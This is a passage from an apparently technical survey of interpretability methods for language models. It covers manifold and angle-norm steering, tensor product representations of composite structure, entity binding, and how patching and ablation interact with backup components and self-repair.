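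In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of comparison on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, confining both paths to 64 dimensions. On weekdays, the energies were almost identical, at 0.1014 for the straight line and 0.1011 for the spline. (These figures are not on the same scale as Wurgaft and colleagues'.) The spline did slightly better on letters and slightly worse on months and ages. Neither method steered well on weekdays. Even at the end of the path, the intended day was the most likely token in only 29% of cases. The result gives reason to doubt that the curve alone explains the original advantage, but it does not settle the question, because the weekday edits barely worked.

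The measure of naturalness also favours manifold steering to some extent. Wurgaft and colleagues drew both manifolds through averages for the same answers in the same order, and the behaviour manifold contains only mixtures typical of these addition questions. If a prompt describes a meeting as "on Monday or Thursday", a model might reasonably split its probability between the two days, but the measure would count this output as unnatural because it is far from the behaviour manifold.

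### Is there anything between the days?

A spline fitted to activations for the days of the week passes through points between Tuesday and Wednesday, whether or not the model uses those points. Engels and colleagues suggested that it does, because phrases such as "early morning" shifted a day's activation towards the day before. Gupta and colleagues tested this and concluded that the circle of days works more like seven separate states.

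They first steered around the circle in equal steps at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B. The output changed little near each day and quickly between days. Steering at layer 28 produced a smoother change. They argue that an edit this close to the output affects the token scores almost directly, so the smooth transitions Wurgaft and colleagues saw at that layer do not show that the underlying variable is continuous.

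The next experiment compared sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}" for 22 hours. Changing the hour moved activations around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size to those from changing the hour. In sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", steering halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An edit of the same size along a direction outside the circle moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on the edit's sign.

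In ordinary web text, activations for the same day of the week were widely scattered, and some lay between the days. To find out why, Gupta and colleagues replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six. Most of the scatter came from the preceding text, which shifted the activations for all seven days together. After they subtracted this common shift, the activations formed seven clusters, and the average scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius.

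These results suggest that both paths leave the natural distribution between one day and the next, though the curve still has the advantage of passing through Tuesday and Wednesday on its way to Thursday. The common shift also favors full-strength linear edits. If the surrounding text moves all the days together, the difference between Monday and Thursday stays about the same, so adding that difference changes the day while preserving the context. Overwriting the activation with an average for Thursday would discard the context.

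Some natural activations also lie inside the circle. Given sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations stayed near the line from the centre to one of the two days but moved inwards as the sentence became less certain. When both days were equally likely, the average radius was 21% to 27% smaller than when the sentence was certain. A slightly smaller radius may therefore represent doubt about the day, although the midpoint between Monday and Thursday is much closer to the centre than these activations were.

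Weekdays may be a special case because there are only seven and the points between them have no names. The staircase also came partly from the scores of the weekday tokens, although a weaker version remained when Gupta and colleagues excluded those tokens. They leave open whether a continuous variable, such as colour, would behave differently.

### Editing a belief about an average

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, studied a variable with meaningful intermediate values. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next number closely matched that distribution. The activations traced a curve as the mean varied from 300 to 700 and the standard deviation stayed at 100.

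Sarfati and colleagues then tried to move the predicted mean from 300 to 500 by adding half the difference between the average activations for 300 and 700. The mean reached 500, but the predictions became much more spread out than they should have been. Steering along the curve kept the spread closer to 100. The straight edit was a fat-handed intervention because it was meant to change only the mean but also changed the spread. A researcher who checked only the mean would have missed the change in spread.

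The model's predictions also widened without any edit when the numbers in a list suddenly switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, and they took about 300 tokens to narrow again. The straight edit may therefore have produced something like a naturally occurring state of uncertainty, but it was still the wrong state for testing a claim about the mean alone, because the spread had changed too.

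### Curves without labelled centroids

To use manifold steering as Wurgaft and colleagues do, a researcher must know the possible values of a variable, label examples of each, and decide whether the curve is open or closed. This is easy for weekdays but much harder for a quality such as politeness.

Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, need only two groups of examples, with and without the desired quality. Their method uses a function $\phi$, built from polynomials of degree two or three, to convert activations into new coordinates. A straight step in these coordinates becomes a curved path when converted back:

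$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h) + \alpha z\big) + \Big[h - \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h)\big)\Big].$$

The vector $z$ points from one group's average to the other's. The term in square brackets adds back what the conversion lost, much like the correction for an SAE's reconstruction error.

Raval and colleagues tested the method on artificial data whose curvature they could set. On strongly curved surfaces, the edited points stayed about three times closer to the surface than with linear steering. They also report that the method outperformed linear steering on two small language models, for several behaviours and emotional tones.

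One argument that real activations are curved is that distances along a learned surface are often much larger than straight-line distances. But the straight-line distances in this argument are measured in the compressed coordinates of an autoencoder. If the decoder doubled every length, the ratio of surface distance to straight-line distance would be 2 even for a flat surface, so a high ratio does not prove curvature.

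Oozeer and colleagues instead train an encoder that places two activations far apart if they lead to very different answers. They then look for the shortest path, as measured by the encoder's distances. The method needs a list of possible answers, but not a label for each prompt or an order for the answers.

| Task | Energy, straight line | Energy, spline | Energy, learned path |
|---|---|---|---|
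| Weekdays | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 |
| Months | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 |
| Letters | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| Ages | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 |

The learned path gave more natural outputs on the two tasks with few answers and less natural ones on the other two. It was much better at reaching its target. On the age task, the intended answer ended with a probability of 0.79 under the learned path and 0.14 under either alternative. Oozeer and colleagues suggest that the alternatives had low energies on the larger tasks partly because they hardly changed the model's output. Their method also had an advantage because it replaced all 4,096 coordinates of the activation, while the alternatives replaced only 64. A low energy is therefore informative only alongside a measure of whether the edit worked.

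A learned map also raises the question of how much freedom it has to fit the data, which applies to learned alignments in general.

### A circle that does not do the arithmetic

Even if steering around a circle changes the answer smoothly, the model may have reached that answer by another method. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February, rather than moving six steps around the circle in which it represents the months.

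The model does use circles for the addition, but they are the wrong size for a calendar. A circle of period $T$ represents a number $n$ as

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right),$$

so numbers that differ by $T$ share the same point. Feucht and colleagues found periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit ordinary decimal addition, where a calendar would need 12. The model uses the same method for other cyclic concepts.

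A researcher who edits only the circle of months can therefore learn how the model represents its answer and still be wrong about how the model calculated it. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in their experiments, which all changed the output directly rather than an intermediate variable such as the 14 in this example.

### Angle and norm

Steering also changes an activation's norm, or length. Suppose an activation is at right angles to the steering direction and we add a vector of length 5. If the activation's norm is 10, the edit turns it by 27 degrees and increases its norm by 12%. If its norm is 20, the same edit turns it by 14 degrees and increases its norm by 3%. The same steering strength therefore has different effects on tokens whose activations have different norms.

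Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separate the two changes. If $s$ is the steering direction and $v$ is the direction of the part of the activation at right angles to it, both of length 1, the edit is

$$h' = \beta\,\lVert h\rVert\left(\gamma s + \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\;v\right).$$

The number $\gamma$ sets how closely the new activation aligns with $s$, and $\beta$ multiplies its norm. With $\beta = 1$, the edit is a pure rotation, which some researchers prefer because it preserves the norm.

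Aparin and Gaintseva tested seven language models on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Probes given only the direction of an activation were about as accurate as probes given the whole activation, and probes given only the norm did little better than chance. So the direction carried nearly all the information about these concepts, but keeping the norm fixed was not always best. With a strong rotation ($\gamma = 0.7$), increasing the norm by 20% improved perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of about 1.8, and changed scores on the steered behaviour by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a strong rotation at a fixed norm leaves too little room for the rest of the context, but they did not test this explanation directly.

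An activation can leave a curve such as the weekday circle even when its norm stays fixed. The norm is the activation's distance from zero across all dimensions, while the circle's radius is measured from the circle's centre within one plane. If most of the activation's length lies outside that plane, a straight-line edit can reduce its distance from the centre to 22% of the radius and barely change the norm.

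## Changing one part of a composite representation

A network that stored only which words or symbols occurred could not distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats", or 4 − 7 from 7 − 4. To answer questions about the first two sentences, it also has to store which animal does the chasing. A researcher who wants to change only the chaser in the network's representation therefore needs a hypothesis about how the network combines words with their roles.

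The simplest version of the linear representation hypothesis fails here. If an activation were the sum of one vector per word, the two sentences would have identical activations, because the order in which vectors are added doesn't change their sum.

### Tensor product representations

Tensor product representations, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed in the late 1980s, solve this by multiplying before adding. Each element of a structure is a filler, such as the word "cats", and its position or function is a role, such as "subject". Fillers and roles each have their own vectors, and the whole structure is

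$$T = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i,$$

where $f \otimes r$ is a table of every entry of the filler vector multiplied by every entry of the role vector.

The smallest case has two fillers, $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (0, 1)$, and two roles, agent $(1, 0)$ and patient $(0, 1)$. Written as a row, the table has four coordinates, which stand for $a$ as agent, $a$ as patient, $b$ as agent and $b$ as patient.

| State | Activation |
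|---|---|
| a acts on b | [1, 0, 0, 1] |
| b acts on a | [0, 1, 1, 0] |
| First state with the third coordinate set to 1 | [1, 0, 1, 1] |
| First state with the first coordinate set to 0 | [0, 0, 0, 1] |

The sum of the two fillers without their roles is (1, 1) for both sentences, so no edit to that sum can swap agent and patient. Changing one coordinate of the full activation doesn't work either, because the result has two agents (third row of the table) or none (fourth row).

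The structure-aware edit subtracts the old product and adds the new one:

$$T' = T - f_{\text{old}} \otimes r + f_{\text{new}} \otimes r.$$

To make b the agent, we subtract [1, 0, 0, 0] and add [0, 0, 1, 0], which gives [0, 0, 1, 1], or "b acts on b". Making a the patient in the same way completes the swap and gives [0, 1, 1, 0], or "b acts on a".

A trained network need not give each word-role pair its own coordinate. Suppose the agent role is (2, 1) and the patient role is (3, 2). Then "a acts on b" is [2, 1, 3, 2] and "b acts on a" is [3, 2, 2, 1], so the two vectors differ in all four coordinates. *Fully Distributed, Flexible Compositional Visual Representations via Soft Tensor Products* (2024) notes more generally that when role vectors have few zeros, each coordinate mixes contributions from several fillers. The edit formula still works unchanged.

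These roles also show why a direction that is good for reading can be bad for writing. We read the agent by taking the dot product of each row of the table with $u = (2, -3)$, which has dot product 1 with the agent role and 0 with the patient role. The smallest edit that changes this reading from a to b adds $(b - a) \otimes u / 13$, where 13 is $u \cdot u$. Although the probe reads the agent perfectly, this edit is fat-handed because it also changes the patient. The patient, which we read with (−1, 2), changes from b to (0.62, 0.38), a mixture that is mostly a.

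### Fitting fillers and roles to a network

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* tests whether trained networks have this structure, using a method called DISCOVER. The researcher proposes a role scheme, which assigns a role to every word or symbol in the input. DISCOVER then learns the filler vectors, the role vectors, a matrix $W$ and a constant $c$ that bring

$$\hat h = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + c$$

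as close as possible to the network's activations. The matrix converts the table into a vector of the right length, and can stretch or rotate it. Finally, the researcher puts $\hat h$ into the network in place of the real activation and checks whether the output is still correct.

One of the test networks read a list of up to six letters and reversed it. When each role combined a letter's position from the left with its position from the right, the approximation gave the correct output at least 99.98% of the time in all ten trained copies. Positions from the right alone did nearly as well. Positions from the left alone did poorly, although they are a reasonable choice of role, and so did a scheme that gave every letter the same role.

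The largest test ran GPT-OSS-20b, a language model with openly available weights, on arithmetic, logic, computer code and three kinds of sentence rewriting. The researchers replaced its activations at every layer for all the input tokens that varied between prompts. When the roles were designed for each task, accuracy dropped by at most 2.36 percentage points.

They then edited parts of the model's own activations. In the problem −2 + 3 × −4, replacing the filler 3 with 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this kind succeeded 97.8% of the time. They also changed roles. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted "polite" as an adjective of the object and added it as an adjective of the subject, which should make the model respond as if the economists were polite. When the task was to change the tense, moving an adjective this way succeeded 98.0%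 of the time. The average success rate over 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%.

Most of these edits changed the activations of many tokens, because in the fitted scheme each token's activation also holds information about the words before it. Editing only the word's own token worked almost as well for replacing a word, but much less well for moving one. Information about the arrangement seems to be spread over several tokens, so a researcher who edited one token at a time could easily miss it.

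DISCOVER learns to reproduce activations, and nothing in its training rewards successful edits. Editing is therefore a more independent test of DISCOVER than of distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains on the outcomes of patches.

### Sentence structure or word order

Moving "polite" also changes its place in the sentence, so the edits might have worked through word order alone. To check this, the researchers compared pairs of edits such as these:

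- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognises the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognises the popular librarian".
- "The dancer recognises the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognises the tutor behind the popular librarian".

Both edits move "popular" from the fifth word to the eighth, but they move it between different grammatical roles. If only word order mattered, the edit made for one sentence should also work on the other. The table gives the range of success rates for each edit on its own kind of sentence and on the other kind.

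| Task and type of phrase | Own kind | Other kind |
|---|---|---|
| Making passive, prepositional phrase | 94–100% | 0–3% |
| Making passive, relative clause | 99–100% | 0–53% |
| Changing tense, prepositional phrase | 100% | 0–7% |
| Changing tense, relative clause | 98–100% | 4–61% |

With prepositional phrases, edits consistent only with word order nearly always failed. With relative clauses, such as "who the careful professor stops", some worked about half the time, so the model may also use word order somewhat. The failed edits were grammatical edits applied to the wrong sentence, so they subtracted "popular" from a role it did not have. The test therefore rules out word order as the whole explanation, but it does not measure how well an edit designed around word order would work.

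Roles based on word order can fit better at other tokens. In seven language models, the researchers studied the activation at the full stop after a sentence. A separately trained decoder could often reconstruct the whole sentence from this activation. For complex sentences, roles based on word order approximated the activation better than grammatical roles did, even when the decoder's task was to produce a grammatical analysis. The right role scheme may therefore depend on which token a researcher edits.

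### Does the network use the roles?

The edits at the full stop changed the output of the added decoder. They show how the activation stores the sentence, but not that the language model uses that structure. The GPT-OSS edits are stronger evidence because the model's own later layers processed the edited activations.

Even there, success does not show that the network uses exactly the fitted scheme, which can include information the network doesn't use. For example, roles that combine positions counted from both ends can perfectly approximate a network that uses only positions counted from the left, since the fitted representations need not depend on the extra information. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* notes that several other formulas for combining fillers with roles are special cases of the one DISCOVER fits, so a good fit does not show which formula the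 network uses.

A network might also have no reusable roles, only an unrelated vector for every pair, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object". The researchers built a network like this with random vectors. DISCOVER approximated it well on the pairs in its training data but failed completely on pairs it had not seen. When the researchers instead built the network from reusable fillers and roles, DISCOVER succeeded on new pairs.

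They therefore left some pairs out when fitting DISCOVER to trained networks. A fit without reusable parts can still place some letters by elimination, and with three unfamiliar letters and three empty positions, it would be right one time in six. Most trained networks did clearly better than this baseline, which is good evidence that they combine fillers and roles systematically. The exceptions were GPT-OSS on arithmetic, even though edits to numbers had worked well there, and a transformer that interleaved letters.

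*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) connects the same formula to ordinary activation patching. Zhang and McCoy used pairs of prompts that differed only in the subject, such as "the linguist will see the student" and "the actor will see the student", followed by a passive sentence for the model to complete with the subject. Instead of running the model on both prompts, they used fitted fillers and roles to calculate the difference between the two prompts' activations. In three language models, the effects of these calculated patches across layers and tokens had a correlation above 0.999 with those of real patches. The formula therefore predicts the effects of patching impressively well, but this is weak evidence for roles because the formula reduces to one vector per word when only the subject varies. A network with an unrelated vector for every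 filler-role pair would also pass this test.

The fitted scheme may also be more regular than the network's own representations. The decoder, though trained only on real activations, reconstructed 96% of complex sentences from DISCOVER's approximations, compared with 71% from the real activations at the full stop in GPT-OSS's middle layer. The researchers take this to mean that the model follows the scheme imperfectly and the approximation removes the noise.

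### Binding attributes to entities

A transformer has a separate activation for each token, so it can also keep two related words apart and mark them as belonging together. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied this with short texts, such as one that places Alice in the French capital and Bob in the Thai capital. They proposed that the model adds a binding vector to each name and each country, with matching vectors for a name and its country:

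$$h_{\text{name}} = f(\text{name}) + b_k, \qquad h_{\text{country}} = g(\text{country}) + b'_k.$$

Here $k$ is the number of the pair. To answer a question about Bob, the model selects the country whose binding vector matches Bob's. Addition is enough to record the pairing because each activation holds only one name or country. If the model added both countries and both binding vectors in one activation, the sum would not show which country went with which vector.

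Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second binding vectors from 500 samples, then used it to swap the vectors of the two countries in LLaMA 30B. The countries stayed the same, but the model matched Alice with Thailand and Bob with France. Accuracy on the original pairing fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping the names' binding vectors had the same effect, and swapping both restored accuracy to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length made almost no difference. The restoration is especially good evidence that the edits changed the binding, because an edit that only damaged the activations would do more damage when applied twice. However, they also found a question-answering task on which the model used a different mechanism.

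Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) later studied how a model retrieves the answer in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. They gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. They proposed that the model first computes a pointer, such as "the first drink", and then looks back to find that drink. In one base story, the drinks are beer and then coffee, and the answer is "coffee". In the source story, the answer is "tea", the first drink.

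Patching the last token after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea", so by then the activation held the drink itself. Patching it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which was not the answer in either run. This result would make sense if the patch copied a pointer to the first drink rather than the answer itself. Counting only "tea" as success would have made the patch at the earlier layers look like a failure.

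This and other studies supported the view that models retrieve an item by its position. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that this account works for short lists but not for long ones. They designed pairs of prompts for which different mechanisms predict different answers. For example:

- Base: Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea, in that order. The question is what Tim loves.
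- Source: Joe loves ale, Ann pie, Pete jam and Tim tea, in that order. The question is what Ann loves.

If a patch at the last token copies a pointer to the second position, the model should output "jam". If it copies the name in the question, the model should look up Ann and output "ale". If it copies a direct pointer to the source's answer, the model should output "pie".

With 20 groups of items, position controlled the answer at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. The position signal was imprecise there and often led to a neighbouring group, and the model also relied on the other two mechanisms. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found this mixture in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The earlier edits had worked on lists of two or three items, which were too short to show that the explanation by position was incomplete.

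They then built a formula that combined all three mechanisms and compared its predictions with the output of Gemma 2 2B after patching, on a scale where 1 means identical. The formula scored 0.95 on average. A formula using only exact position scored 0.44, slightly worse than the 0.50 from treating every item as equally likely. A position-only formula that allowed for imprecision scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which item in the group was requested.

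## Backup components and joint causes

An edit can target the right coordinates and set them to natural values but still leave the output unchanged, because another component can produce the same output on its own. Philosophers ran into this problem when they tried to define causation, and both of their standard cases have counterparts in neural networks.

### Overdetermination and preemption

According to the counterfactual theory of causation, which goes back to David Hume and was developed by David Lewis in the 1970s, an event depends on a cause if the event would not have happened without that cause. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment, each hard enough to break it. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so the breakage depends on neither throw, although it would be odd to say that neither caused it. Philosophers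 call this overdetermination.

Now suppose Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle. This is a case of preemption, because her throw alone caused the bottle to break, but without it, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later.

Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that ablation and patching miss the same causes because they rely on the same counterfactual test. The earlier example of a network that stores the same variable in two places is a case of overdetermination, because ablating either copy alone changes nothing.

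In 2024, Mueller knew of cases of preemption in language models but no confirmed case of true overdetermination. Components with the same function usually add to each other's effects, so ablating any one of them makes a measurable difference.

Mueller also warns that when one event depends on a second, and the second depends on a third, the first does not always depend on the third. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, a component can strongly affect an intermediate variable but barely affect the output. An earlier study of how the small language model Pythia 70M continues numbered lists had found a feature for "the next item in a sequence", but nothing that explained what activated it. Mueller repeated the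 search, measuring effects on that feature rather than on the output, and found a chain from features for particular numbers, through features for lists of numbers, to features for increasing lists.

### Corrupting and restoring

Suppose two attention heads, A and B, feed the output. Each has the value 1 if it carries the right information and 0 otherwise. The network answers correctly in the OR case if at least one head is 1, and in the AND case only if both are.

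Both heads have the value 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt. Corrupting, or noising, means running the model on the clean prompt and patching in a value from the corrupted one. Restoring, or denoising, means running the model on the corrupted prompt and patching in a value from the clean one.

| Run | A, B | OR case | AND case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 1, 1 | correct | correct |
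| Clean prompt, A corrupted | 0, 1 | correct | wrong |
| Clean prompt, both corrupted | 0, 0 | wrong | wrong |
| Corrupted prompt | 0, 0 | wrong | wrong |
| Corrupted prompt, B restored | 0, 1 | correct | wrong |
| Corrupted prompt, both restored | 1, 1 | correct | correct |

As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, corrupting one head at a time finds both heads in the AND case and neither in the OR case, while restoring does the reverse. The results differ because, as the table shows, corrupting A and restoring B both put the heads in the state (0, 1), but the researcher compares that state with a different starting point each time. Corrupting A tests whether the network needs A, and restoring B tests whether B is enough.

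Subtracting a head's restoring effect from its corrupting effect measures how the heads interact. If a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the interaction is −1 in the OR case and +1 in the AND case. It is 0 if the heads' contributions add.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects for all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, using corrupted prompts with no repeated name. One name-copying head had the largest restoring effect, 2.575, but ranked twelfth by corrupting effect, at 0.294. Nine heads that help detect the repeated name all ranked in the top 26 by corrupting effect, but only one of them did by restoring effect. Detecting the repetition helps only if later heads can act on it, as in the AND case.

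The size of the disagreement depends on the prompts. When the corrupted prompts swapped the names, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.919. When the corrupted prompts had no repeated name, the correlation was 0.509, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction disappears if the later layers respond linearly over the range of the edit.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use both corrupting and restoring to sort the connections between components. They label a connection AND if only corrupting finds it, OR if only restoring finds it, and additive if both do. On the IOI task, the OR connections into a component came almost entirely from heads with the same function, while AND connections typically came from heads with different functions. The labels depend on how many connections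 each search keeps, since a search that keeps too many will make some additive connections look like AND or OR. The team kept the same number from each search, which is reasonable but doesn't guarantee correct labels.

Patching in both directions still misses a backup head that is inactive on the clean prompt, because restoring that head copies in a clean activation that contains nothing useful.

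### Self-repair

Suppose one attention head adds 2.0 to the logit of the correct answer and a later head adds 0.2. When a researcher ablates the earlier head, the later head's contribution rises to 1.5. The logit loses 2.0 and regains 1.3, so it falls by only 0.7.

The earlier head's direct effect is 2.0, which is what it adds to the logit if everything else stays fixed. Its total effect is 0.7, which is what the ablation measures. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between the two changes:

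$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect} = -0.7 - (-2.0) = 1.3.$$

The same self-repair of 1.3 can occur without any component taking over the head's function. Suppose that, instead of a backup head, a later MLP layer normally subtracts 1.3 in response to the head's 2.0. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit again falls by 0.7. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure, because the ablation stops a later component from erasing part of the signal.

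Normalisation can also compensate for part of an ablated head's effect. Before calculating the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its length. Ablating a head tends to shorten the residual stream, so the network divides by a smaller number and all the remaining contributions grow. If the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the remaining contributions grow by 2%, the new logit is 1.02 × 14.5 = 14.79. The total effect is only 0.21, although no later head or MLP layer has changed its output.

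### Early evidence from language models

Researchers first saw self-repair in the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues found "backup" heads that do not normally copy the name to the output but start doing so when the three main name-copying heads are ablated. They listed eight backups, and found them only because they ablated the main heads together.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for the same behaviour in factual recall. They gave 1,209 prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", to a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They used resample ablation on one layer at a time, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the logit of the model's original answer.

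For most layers and prompts, ablating a layer lowered the logit of the top answer by less than the layer's direct effect, even though an ablation may also disrupt later layers. When an attention layer was ablated, another attention layer often increased its contribution. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers that normally lowered the top answer's logit also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

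Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2's backup components came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Chinchilla was trained without dropout and still shows self-repair, so self-repair does not require dropout. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training sometimes breaks components by accident and so favours networks that can cope.

Rushing and Nanda then tested individual heads on ordinary text. They used resample ablation on each head in Pythia-1B and measured the effect over a million tokens. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, and they found the same in other model families. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so the prediction improved after the ablation.

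Normalisation alone could make up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, though Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication. Resample ablation of one head in Pythia-160M increased the scale of the remaining contributions on about 91% of the tokens where that head contributed most, while zero ablation increased it on all of them. Some self-repair is therefore a side effect of the edit, and a researcher can reduce it by choosing a less disruptive replacement value.

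Anti-erasure often depended on a few neurons, which varied from token to token. In the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten contributors to repair for more than 16% of the tokens examined.

### Finding dormant backups

Most methods for ranking components measure each one in the intact model. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that no such score can always tell a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant component, because both can have the same activation, the same gradient and no effect when ablated. Their method measures each candidate $u$ twice, before and after ablating a known set of components $S$:

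$$\text{score}(u) = E(u \text{ after ablating } S) - E(u \text{ in the intact model}).$$

Here $E$ is the size of the change in the model's output when the researcher ablates $u$. A component scores zero if ablating it has no effect either time or an equally large effect both times, so the method picks out components whose importance grows.

Gong and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small, with the three main name-copying heads as $S$. Ablating these heads reduced the average logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of the eight documented backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The method ranked a documented backup above another head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best score from the intact model and 50% for chance.

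Two controls support this result. The first replaced $S$ with other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths. The figure fell to 40%, so the backups respond to the loss of these particular heads rather than to damage in general. The second ablated the three heads in $S$ but held the top eight backup candidates at their original outputs so that the candidates could not compensate. This reduced the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when eight random heads were held instead, although the result for random heads varied widely.

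The evidence from other tasks and models is weaker. Scores agreed in direction with measured repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123. Another set of tests used the method to find heads that continue repeated sequences in eight other models. Adding the selected heads to an incomplete circuit worked better than adding random heads in all eight models, but better than adding the model's next strongest heads of the same type in only five.

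### When patching and ablation disagree without repair

A component can seem decisive in a patching experiment and dispensable in an ablation even if no other component changes. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) studies networks that choose between two procedures based on the sign of a score. Its ablations edit the weights to delete a few directions from a component's output on every input.

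For example, suppose the score is ½ plus the contributions of three components. Each component contributes 1 on an input that calls for procedure A and −½ on an input that calls for procedure B. The score is then 3.5 on the first input and −1 on the second.

| Edit on the input that calls for B | Score | Procedure chosen |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | B |
| Patch one component from the other input | 0.5 | A |
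| Ablate one component | −0.5 | B |
| Ablate all three | 0.5 | A |

Patching any one component changes the choice, but ablating any one does not. Patching changes the score by 1.5, the difference between the component's two values, while ablation removes only its current value of −½. A network can therefore have redundant components, and patching and ablation can give contradictory results about them, without self-repair.

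Ablating all three components leaves a score of ½ on both inputs, so the network always uses procedure A. Khemais calls this loss of choice between procedures conditional collapse. The two scores become equal when the ablated components account for the whole difference between them. If the components' contributions also average zero over the two inputs, the new score is halfway between the original scores.

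Khemais tested the theory on small transformers trained to look up a value by its key, with a marker showing whether the key was written plainly or in code. In one network, patching the first MLP layer changed the answer 85% of the time, but after an ablation at the same place the network still answered 57% of the affected kind of prompt correctly. Adding a component to an ablation can also change the kind of failure as well as its severity. In another network, ablating one head made the network decode 93% of the keys that were already plain. Ablating the MLP in the same layer as well reversed the error, and the network read 97.7% of coded keys as if they were plain.

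The theory fits these networks only loosely. Even with some tolerance, its conditions for guaranteeing a collapse held in 10% of cases, although the predicted outcome occurred in 44.5%. One reason is that ablating a head changes the input to the MLP in the same layer, and a simple sum of contributions leaves out this effect. Across 39 ablations, the theory's predictions became less accurate as this interaction grew (rank correlation −0.83).

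### Joint ablation

One remedy is to ablate components together, but the number of combinations grows very quickly. The 144 heads in GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 2 × 10⁴³ sets in total. Gong and colleagues avoid this search with a method that needs only two measurements per candidate. However, the method needs a known set to remove first, so it cannot begin if two heads overdetermine the answer and removing either one alone has no effect.

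Larger ablations can also be hard to interpret. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit reduced the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads reduced it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads helped the model while the circuit was intact, but pushed its output towards the wrong name once the circuit was ablated.

Ablating everything outside a proposed circuit at once can hide errors because the effects of the removed components can cancel. If one component adds 1 to the logit and another subtracts 1, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, although removing either one alone would change it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which splits a network's weights into simple parts, therefore requires that every subset of the supposedly unimportant parts be removable. Testing every subset is impractical, so the method removes random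 amounts of these parts. This makes a hidden dependence more likely to show up but cannot rule one out.

### Path patching and frozen components

Path patching changes what one component sends to another along chosen connections and keeps the original value everywhere else. In the self-repair example, a researcher could remove the earlier head's contribution to the logits but give the later head its normal input. The later head would stay at 0.2, and the logit would fall by the full 2.0. Holding the later head fixed during an ordinary ablation gives the same result. To remove the effect of normalisation as well, the researcher must fix the scale.

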